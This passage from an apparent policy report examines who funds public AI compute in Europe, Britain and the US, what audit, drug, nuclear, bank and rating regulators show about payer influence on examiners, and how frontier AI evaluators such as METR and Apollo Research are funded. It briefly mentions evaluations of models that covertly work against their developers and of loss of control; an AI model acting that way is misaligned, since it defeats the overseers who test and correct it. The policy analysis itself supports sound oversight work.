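The public side keeps some control. Each site must have a public governance body made up of the European Commission and the states that fund the site. The consortium needs this body's approval for major changes of ownership or purpose, and for access by non-European organisations that might threaten EU interests. The operator must also report every year on how the Union's hours were used. This lets officials find out whether anyone wanted the hours, which is otherwise hard to tell when access is free.

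### The July 2026 call

On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited consortia to bid for up to seven gigafactories. It chose to buy access time rather than equipment, so the 34% in the example is an upper limit. Payments start only when a site passes a technical audit and begins work, no later than 18 months after the contract, and continue for five years. The public pays nothing to a consortium that never finishes its site.

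| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum processors in the first phase (H100 equivalent) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum processors in the second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Union money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Union money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

States must at least match the Union's money in both phases, so public funding could reach €10 billion. EuroHPC JU expects this to attract more than €20 billion of private investment. But only the first phase has a budget, with €1 billion from the Union and, if every site goes ahead, at least as much from the states. Together, these amounts are about a fifth of the €10 billion. The other €4 billion of Union money depends on an EU budget for 2028–2034 that governments have yet to adopt.

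Under these ceilings, a medium site could receive at most €500 million from the Union, or 12.5% of the cost of the €4 billion computer in the worked example. A large site could receive the full €680 million, but only if the second phase goes ahead. Without that phase, public money would equal only a tenth of the equipment cost if the consortium still installed all its equipment.

National governments have also made few firm promises beyond the first phase. Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy compute jointly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*, but their contributions to the second phase are only indicative. Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reports that Spain and Portugal have together committed €200 million, exactly the minimum for the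 first phase of a large site. Spain has secured another €50 million for the second phase, where matching the Union's maximum contribution would take €800 million. The money is also tied to location. Before the call opened, EuroHPC JU explained that a state whose site was not chosen would not have to pay, though it could choose to support a site elsewhere. This makes it easier for finance ministries to agree, but it also means most governments will pay for the site on their own territory, even if another site would offer users better value.

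EuroHPC JU had not selected any consortium by late November 2026. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers. Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so the lack of early offers is weak evidence that companies were not interested. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that on 5 November the organisers extended the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their national budgets. The deadline for large sites remained 3 December.

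Some consortia have announced plans to bid. Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three other firms are bidding for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). A French group has help from GENCI, the public agency that buys the country's supercomputers, and from the national computing research institute Inria (The Next Web, *French companies bid $10bn*). An earlier round drew 76 expressions of interest, but these were non-binding, so the firms were not yet risking billions.

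### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain's main programme is smaller and fully public. The AI Research Resource began in 2023 with about £300 million of government money and two computers. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia processors and cost £225 million. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, started with 1,024 Intel processors. The universities operate the machines, and researchers and small firms apply for free time through calls that the national research funder runs.

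Isambard-AI went from announcement to full service in a little under two years, quick for a public project, but the programme's funding has been unsteady. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans that its predecessor had announced but not funded, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource and £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for the Edinburgh machine, and it has also said it will expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. A laboratory that had planned its work around the Edinburgh computer would have lost at least ten months. The five-year contracts in rail law are meant to prevent such reversals.

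Of these governments, only Britain's explicitly promised computing time to a safety tester. When it set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023, it said the institute would have priority access to the national machines, but it did not publish a guaranteed number of hours. Priority may be more useful than a fixed share, because a tester needs much more computing time when a company is about to release a model, but the promise does not cover outside auditors.

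The institute also obtains computing time for others. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, launched in July 2025 with up to £5 million of cloud credits from Amazon. Researchers could use the credits without waiting for a new computer to be built. However, Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

### The US National AI Research Resource and its successors

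In January 2023 a US federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. A year later the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, started a much smaller pilot without comparable funding. The pilot gives researchers time on existing federal supercomputers and passes on donations from companies, but has no computer or chips of its own.

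Nvidia offered about $30 million of computing and software, and Microsoft offered $20 million of cloud credits. The first round, in May 2024, gave resources to 35 projects, and by mid-2025 the pilot had supported several hundred research teams. Agencies and companies own and run what they contribute, while the foundation handles applications.

Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the pilot's first priority topics, which helped safety researchers' applications but did not reserve compute hours for them. OpenAI made the most specific offer, promising up to $1 million of access to its models for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. The weakness of relying on donations is that the company whose models are under study decides how much access to give and can decline to renew it.

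In 2025 the foundation invited bids for a permanent operations centre, offering up to $35 million over five years, or about $7 million a year. The task force had proposed roughly $430 million a year. The two sums cover different things, since the centre would mainly coordinate machines that others pay for, but the gap shows how far the plan shrank.

Federal attention has since moved to the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories. An executive order in November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission to connect the laboratories' computers and data for scientific discovery. The department has also changed how it acquires machines. In October 2025 Reuters reported, citing a department official, that the department planned new AI supercomputers with the chip maker AMD. The department would host the computers, the companies would supply the machines and capital, and both sides would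 share the computing time.

Here the state contributes land, power and staff, and companies provide the processors, which lose value fastest. This gets machines running sooner than an appropriation from Congress would, but the companies presumably expect a large share of the computing hours. Neither the Genesis Mission nor these partnerships set aside computing time for safety testing when they were announced.

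### CalCompute and Empire AI

California has not yet built CalCompute, its planned public cloud for AI. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, calls for a 14-member consortium of academics, trade unionists, consumer advocates and technology experts to design a cloud that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. CalCompute would preferably be based at the University of California, which could accept private donations for it. The law sets no budget or number of processors, and the CalCompute provisions take effect only once the legislature provides money.

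The consortium is supposed to consider who should get access, so it could recommend reserving a share of compute hours for safety testing. Reserving them now would be easier than taking hours away later from users who already depend on them.

New York's Empire AI, a group of universities, moved faster by starting with money. It began in 2024 with more than $400 million. The state promised up to $275 million, and universities and private donors promised most of the rest. Its computers are at the University at Buffalo. With few members and matching funds, it was able to start buying equipment within months, but researchers outside the member institutions benefit less.

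| Programme | Who pays | Who owns | Who operates | Time for safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | Union and host countries | Mostly EuroHPC JU | Public computing centres | No reserved share |
| EU gigafactories | Consortium, with public purchase of hours | Consortium | Consortium | No reserved share |
| UK AI Research Resource | Government | Public sector | Universities | Priority for the government's tester, no published number of hours |
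| US pilot | Federal agencies and company donors | Agencies and companies | Agencies and companies | A priority topic, no reserved share |
| CalCompute | State, possibly donors | Undecided | Preferably the University of California | Undecided |

### What a reserved share would provide

The gigafactory rules come closest to a reserve where they let the governing board set special conditions for "strategic" and "security" projects. Article 12b does not mention testing AI models, but the board could probably treat testing as either kind of project. A government evaluator would in any case qualify for free computing time as a public body. A private auditor would have to qualify as a small firm doing innovation work, and a routine paid audit might not count as innovation.

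The tender also lists auditing tools among the services that sites should offer, to help users comply with the EU's AI Act. These tools would help a company or ministry check its own system, but they do not provide computing time for independent testers.

Even a small reserve would give safety testers a lot of compute by researchers' standards. Suppose the public side holds 34% of a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and sets aside 1% of its hours for safety testing. Testers would then have the equivalent of about 340 H100s running all year, or nearly 3 million processor-hours. This is about 60 times the largest grant that a small firm can get through the AI factories' four-day route.

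How much public computing time testers could use depends on which models they can get. Evaluators who test a closed model through its maker's service use the maker's processors and need little computing of their own. Public computing time matters more for studying models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, developing new test methods, and running a closed model on independent computers if its maker agrees to provide a copy.

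Few AI companies are likely to hand a model over to a gigafactory, because its operator may compete with them or serve their competitors. The tender does not require sites to handle formally classified information. Tests for dangerous weapons knowledge sometimes use such information, so governments would still need small secure facilities of their own.

### The case for public compute

Supporters of public compute point first to the shortage outside the large companies. In a 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions, by Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues, about two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources three out of five or lower. Only about one in ten had access to H100s, then among the best processors available. The sample is small and self-selected, but the result fits the experience of public programmes that receive more requests for computing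 time than they can meet.

The economic argument supports free computing time for published research and public tests, but not for a start-up's private product work. Both the AI factories and Article 12b allow free time for such work. If start-ups paid at least the direct cost, the budget would buy more hours for researchers.

Independence is a stronger reason for public compute where safety is concerned. An evaluator that depends on donated credits, or rents from a cloud company that also backs an AI developer, has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. Publicly provided computing time removes that source of pressure. A public computer also means that some people outside the companies have experience with large systems, and regulators need to be able to hire such people.

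European governments add a fourth reason, control over their own infrastructure. The EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its key digital products and services, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU information site. Gigafactories would reduce this reliance only partly, because most of their processors will be American, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the processors. This dependence matters less for safety work than for industrial policy, since test results are just as valid on American processors.

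### Slow construction and uncertain demand

The record mostly supports the objection that governments build public compute too slowly to keep up with the largest AI companies. The EU announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025 and at one point expected to open bidding late that year. The legal basis took effect in January 2026, the call opened in July, and part of it now closes in February 2027. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for starting operation, and the latest delay makes that harder to meet. By contrast, Elon Musk's xAI said it installed 100,000 processors in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, and it doubled the number within months.

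The planned sites may also be too small. The regulation defines a gigafactory as three to four times as large as Europe's best public computers, a size that private sites had already passed when the regulation took effect. A facility that opens in 2028 with 40,000 H100 equivalents will be useful to European firms and universities, but it is unlikely to be used to train the world's most capable models.

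Buying hours answers part of this criticism, because officials do not have to choose the processors or manage the construction, and a late consortium gets no money. But the public side can still misjudge the price. Bidders must quote prices for the whole contract, and in the second phase the cost per unit of computing performance only has to stay at or below the original level. If computing gets much cheaper over those years, as it has so far, a ceiling set in 2026 will not protect the public budget, but an annual price review against the open market would.

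The larger uncertainty is demand. Open Future, a European think tank that works on digital public goods, argues in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) that European customers alone may not need this much computing at first. Bidders must show evidence of customers, such as letters of intent, but the customers may be global cloud companies. Those companies can keep operational control over the capacity they rent, and some of the EU's sovereignty conditions then do not apply to their services. The sites might therefore depend on the American firms they are meant to free Europe from. The German AI industry association, KI Bundesverband (2026), had asked EuroHPC JU in March to exclude consortia in which non-European cloud providers hold a dominant position.

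EuroHPC JU says large customers make a site viable early on, and requires bidders to plan to widen the customer base later. An EU-controlled company must also lead each consortium. Relying on large customers at first is commercially reasonable, since a site without users benefits nobody. But once a cloud company holds a long contract, the operator has little reason to replace it with hundreds of small European users.

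Taxpayers also bear less of the demand risk for a gigafactory than for a state-built railway. If few trains use the railway, taxpayers carry nearly all the loss, whereas if a gigafactory fails to find customers, the consortium loses most and the public loses the value of any computing hours it bought but could not use. But governments would probably come under pressure to rescue the site, as they did with Railtrack, particularly if hospitals, ministries and universities relied on it.

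For safety work, these arguments favour buying time on existing computers. A testing body needs hundreds or a few thousand processors before a model is released, so it can't wait until 2028 for them. Britain's promise of priority on a public machine and its use of donated cloud credits both provided computing sooner than a new site would have. Buying time makes testers dependent on the seller, so they would benefit from contracts with more than one provider.

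### Proposals for an allied frontier project

Some proposals go further and would have allied governments build frontier AI with private companies. Supporters hope a joint project would replace a race between companies, or at least give governments a direct say over safety.

In 2025 Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, suggested Intelsat as a model. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members invested roughly in proportion to their use of the system, and their voting power was based on their investment. A private American company, Comsat, represented the United States, managed the system and at first held about 61% of the shares. A similar body for AI would let a leading country keep effective control while giving its partners a guaranteed stake.

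Under Article 12b, as in Intelsat, partners get access according to how much they pay. The European version is much more modest, because the partners buy hours on computers that companies own, and they have no say in what the companies build with the remaining hours.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a European-led "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva, and estimates that it would cost roughly €30–35 billion over the first three years. This is about the combined public and private cost of all seven gigafactories. Governments would have to provide most of the money, which seems unlikely soon given the trouble European states have had in committing €1 billion to match the Union's first-phase funding.

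A smaller version would support only safety research. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues described an international "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers large amounts of compute and access to advanced models. Their main concerns were that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models, where their work could have more effect, and that companies might refuse to share their models for security or commercial reasons.

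Under the larger proposals, a government-built model would also not provide access to the models that private companies release. To replace the AI race, a joint project would have to include the leading companies, which are mostly American and now have better access to capital than most governments. It would therefore depend far more on Washington than on a European budget.

Under the gigafactory contracts, a participating state that hosts no site may buy computing hours on the same terms as one that does. A group of allied countries could use such a framework to buy a shared block of time for testing. Each would then pay for a share of the work instead of leaving it to the others.

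## Experiments and records on who pays an examiner

A train operator pays a track access charge to get track it can use, and the infrastructure manager isn't paid for a verdict. But a company that pays to have its product tested usually wants it to pass, and the tester has a reason to be lenient if the company can hire someone else next time.

A compulsory levy on AI companies would therefore do little good if it gave them influence over the testers. Regulators and auditors in other industries have faced this risk for decades, and in one case researchers ran an experiment on it.

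### Auditors who worked for the plants they audited

The experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant the researchers studied hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm sent a team three times a year, for about a day each time, to measure air and water pollution, then reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

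As safeguards, the system required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and to get a new certificate every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports and close a plant that broke its limits.

The low price of audits suggested that the safeguards were not working. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, some auditors could not have been taking the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review.

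### What the Gujarat trial changed

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 of these under new rules at random and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

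1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported, from a central pool of money raised for the study.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

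Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the plants audited under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

### Effects on false reports and pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but re-checks found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the re-checked readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

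The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and their auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules. The drop in false reports was therefore not simply a result of better auditors choosing to work under those rules. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, as 39% of particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

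About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The pollution result is less certain than the one on false reports, because a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell by almost half.

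The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

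### What the trial could not separate

The trial changed four things at once, and its sample was too small to test each one alone, so it cannot show that changing who pays would have been enough. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped just as the accuracy payments began, which suggests those payments had an effect of their own, but the trial did not randomise their timing. Firms that had recently been re-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules.

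The parts probably depended on each other. A better-paid auditor could keep the extra money unless someone checked the work. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe. Re-checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients.

The trial also did not test a user fee, since plants under the new rules paid nothing for their audits. Gujarat came closer to testing one when it extended the reforms across the state in 2015. Plants now pay a fixed price, and software assigns their auditors at random. The new guidelines also require someone to check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The state can therefore make plants pay without letting them choose their auditors, just as it can separate paying from owning. J-PAL gives no figures for how accurate the reports have been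 since then.

### US drug-review fees

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may go on sale. In the year to September 2025, fees covered $1.36 billion (77%) of the agency's spending on drug review and taxes covered the other $399 million, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

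Several rules keep the fee separate from the decision. The law sets a formula for how much the FDA should raise in fees each year. Four fifths is meant to come from annual fees on drugs already approved and one fifth from application fees, which companies owe when they apply, before they know the outcome. The money goes into a common pool, and the FDA calls it "not a fee for service". Approving one more drug mainly spreads the annual fees over more products. The agency must also spend a minimum amount of tax money, $288 million in 2025, or lose the right to spend the fees. Small companies can get their first application fee waived.

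A company cannot buy approval for its own drug by paying FDA fees, but the industry as a whole has more influence over the terms. The fee law expires every five years, next on 30 September 2027, and without renewal the FDA would lose its power to collect the money, as the trade association BIO (2026) points out. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate in private over how to use the fees, and the FDA holds separate meetings for the public. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*, found that 45 of the 54 attendees they checked at the latest round had ties to the drug industry.

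Reviews became much faster after the fees began. The median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the new law, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians. That drop alone does not prove that the fees were the cause, but *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* summarises studies linking the fees to shorter reviews and the extra staff to better performance.

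Researchers dispute whether faster review caused errors. The fees came with deadlines, now six months for the most important drugs and ten for most others. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety withdrawals and warnings later. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data contained errors and left out obvious explanations. With corrected data, they found no robust or significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and so had an interest in the result, but that does not make the corrections wrong.

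Even if Carpenter and colleagues are right, the deadlines caused the harm, and a tax-funded agency could face the same deadlines. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and two other researchers had earlier argued that more staff and less reliance on deadlines would keep reviews just as efficient at lower risk.

The evidence on independence is more worrying but harder to interpret. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites research arguing that repeated renegotiation has increased the industry's influence and led the FDA to accept weaker clinical data. Lower standards may also reflect demand for faster access from patients with no other treatment. Some conflicts of interest would exist even without fees. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports a study in which 15 of 55 FDA reviewers of blood and cancer drugs later worked or consulted for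 the industry.

### Nuclear safety and bank supervision

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, must recover nearly all its budget from fees, apart from some activities that Congress excludes. Its 2026 budget is $971.5 million, of which about $152 million is excluded, so fees should cover about 84%. The agency sets its fees each year in a public rule, within limits set by Congress. It charges for licensing and inspection work and also charges licence holders annual fees.

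In 2026 the NRC capped its service fees on the president's orders (*Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026; NRC letter to Congress, 2026). The caps were meant to make costs predictable and the agency more efficient, but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports new reactors, doubted that they would improve efficiency. Since the agency must still recover its budget, other licence holders presumably pay for work above a cap.

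Research on how these fees affect the NRC's speed or accuracy is thin, but one serious error is well documented. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had let the plant delay an inspection, and the agency's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. Fees are not an obvious explanation, because the NRC collected them from all its licence holders and did not depend on this one, and because tax-funded regulators also worry about what their orders cost.

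Bank supervision offers clearer evidence that fees can distort an examiner's judgement. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gets about 94% of its money from assessments on them and none from Congress. It sets the rates itself and may consider a bank's size, activities and financial condition. In September 2025 it cut its main rates by 30% on a bank's first $40 billion of assets and by 22% above that (OCC, 2025).

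A bank can leave the OCC by switching to a state licence. The agency then loses the bank's fees, so it has a reason to keep large banks happy. Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela studied points at which federal regulators' fee schedules change slope. They found evidence that fees made supervision more lenient, and that banks responded by taking on more debt and risk.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, is a severe example of this problem. It got 12–15% of its revenue from Washington Mutual in the years before that bank failed in 2008. A US Senate inquiry found that the office's examiners had recorded hundreds of serious problems at the bank, but that their superiors had done little to make the bank fix them. Congress abolished the office in 2010 and gave most of its work to the OCC.

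### Credit ratings paid for by bond issuers

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, Standard & Poor's followed in 1974, and issuers have paid the largest agencies since. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used the gap between the two switches to study the effect of the payer alone, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After it switched, its ratings rose to match. The increase came on bonds that were expected to bring higher fees or had weaker credit.

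Later studies also fit the idea that fees bias ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite one that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Another study found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with clients.

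If investors paid for ratings again, free riding would return, because investors can pass a rating on to others who have not paid. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which rating agencies would collect fees upfront, so that their income did not depend on the issuer accepting the rating. But issuers could still take their next bond to another agency. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to some complex debt products, much as Gujarat later assigned auditors, but the final law required only a study of the idea.

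### When a fee buys a verdict

| Examiner | Who pays | Who sets the fee | Can the payer change examiner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors before reform | The plant | The plant and auditor, by bargaining | Yes |
| Gujarat auditors since 2015 | The plant | Fixed under state policy | No, software assigns one |
| FDA drug review | Companies 77%, taxpayers 23% | A formula in law, after talks with industry | No |
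| NRC | Licence holders about 84% | The agency, within the law | No, for a power reactor |
| OCC | Banks about 94% | The agency | Yes, by switching to a state licence |
| Large credit rating agencies | Mostly bond issuers | The agency and issuer | Yes |

A fee is most likely to bias a verdict when the payer can respond to a bad result by paying less or hiring someone else. This matters more than the share of the examiner's budget that fees cover. Rating agencies and the old Gujarat auditors faced this pressure on every job. The FDA gets most of its money from companies, but it does not lose an applicant's fee when it rejects a drug. The most important protection therefore seems to be preventing the payer from choosing the examiner. The fee should also follow a published formula and be due before the result, and it must be high enough to pay for the work.

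These rules would not stop a lazy or corrupt examiner, so someone independent has to repeat a random sample of the work. They also would not prevent the payers from acting together when the fee law comes up for renewal. A minimum amount of tax money would help with that, as would a financial reserve like the FDA's, which is meant to cover 10 to 14 weeks of operations, and negotiations open to people without ties to the industry.

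No single payer should supply much of an examiner's budget, but this is harder to arrange in AI than in banking. If five frontier companies split the budget equally, each would provide 20%, a larger share than Washington Mutual contributed to its regulator's budget. Tax money would have to cover a large part of the budget to bring each company's share down to a few per cent.

### Why AI tests are harder to check

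Gujarat's re-checks worked because the colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places, with the same methods, against a written limit. A tester of a frontier AI model has to decide which dangers to look for, how hard to push the model and what counts as a failure, so two honest teams can get different answers. Linking testers' pay to agreement with a checker might lead them to copy the checker's methods, when the most valuable result could be a danger that nobody else had looked for.

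Re-checks could still cover simpler facts, such as whether the tester ran the tests it described on the model version it named, and whether it reported every result. Gujarat's plants knew the dates of their audits and could clean up for the day, but the colleges came unannounced to re-check them. Surprise would be harder to achieve with AI, because an outside tester usually needs the company to arrange access first.

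Random assignment also needs examiners who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, while few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an examiner needs time to learn a client's business. These would probably suit AI better than a new tester every year, but they would also give the tester more time to grow close to the company.

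Mistakes by drug and bank examiners eventually lead to withdrawn medicines and failed banks, which researchers can count, though they still disagree about the FDA's record after decades of approvals. AI has no comparable record, and a danger that testers miss might not cause visible harm for years, if at all. Evidence from other industries is therefore a reason not to let AI companies choose and pay their own testers, but it can't be used to estimate how much more accurate the tests would be if someone else chose and paid the testers.

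## Who pays for and runs frontier AI evaluation now

Taxpayers, donors and AI companies each pay part of the cost of frontier AI evaluation, and none of them controls everything an evaluator needs. METR, one of the best-known outside testers, takes no money from AI companies. This removes the most obvious pressure on it, but the companies still decide whether it gets access, supply much of the computing it uses and can remove confidential material from its reports.

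### Government evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute is the best funded of the government testers. In 2025 it reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Taxpayers fund it, and it has priority access to Britain's public computers. It tests companies' models before release under voluntary agreements, so a company could stop cooperating without breaking the law.

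Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, less than an eighth of the British institute's budget a year later. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 and shifted its focus towards national security and technical standards, but its agreements with AI companies are still voluntary.

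The European AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many of them work on research funding and industrial policy. The office buys some of its testing expertise from outside. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing the most serious risks, and METR has a contract to advise the office on loss of control.

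### Non-profits and their donors

METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, so British taxpayers pay for some of its work. Its first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes parallel work at the research institute RAND, focused on how people might misuse AI.

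METR is small. It lists about two dozen technical staff, besides its managers and its policy and operations teams. In its *Progress Report* (2025), written for donors, METR estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all.

METR's funding rules have become stricter. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company, according to its *Why donate?* page. It does accept large amounts of free tokens (the units of text a model processes) from the companies, which normally charge for them.

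Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, has moved away from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, once recommended a grant of about $2.2 million for Apollo's general costs. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. Apollo also sells software for monitoring AI agents, so the companies it evaluates are potential customers for that software.

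| Evaluator | Who pays | Where the computing comes from | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | National computers, and companies' own machines for closed models | The institute, within its agreements with companies |
| CAISI | Taxpayers | Mostly companies' own machines for closed models | The US government, within its agreements with companies |
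| European AI Office | EU budget | Companies, which must give access on request | The Commission |
| METR | Donors, with a few public contracts | Largely free tokens and access from companies | METR, after companies remove confidential material |
| Apollo Research | Customers, and earlier donors | OpenAI, for its current work there | Apollo, after OpenAI removes confidential material |
| Transluce | Not OpenAI, for its current work there | OpenAI | Transluce, after OpenAI removes confidential material |

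### METR inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing through a company's ordinary service, shortly before it released a model. In September 2026 several AI companies promised to let evaluators work inside their offices, and Anthropic was the first to publish its terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its models is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, so the company wants trusted outsiders to see it and report their conclusions. Six METR staff now have company laptops, desks and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

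Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports. It can still require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Sizov (2026), a reporter for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quotes another term that lets METR tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

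METR's first major report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much the categories can cover. It studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the material could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and people worried about an AI race might share it, but it means readers must largely take METR's conclusions on trust.

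Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which a regulator stations examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the working conditions better than the legal position, because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, and they report to an agency that can order changes. METR's staff work at Anthropic with the company's permission, and donors pay their salaries.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two have a commercial partnership to bring Anthropic's models to business customers. Accenture could lose some of that business if it wrote a harsh report.

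### OpenAI's four agreements

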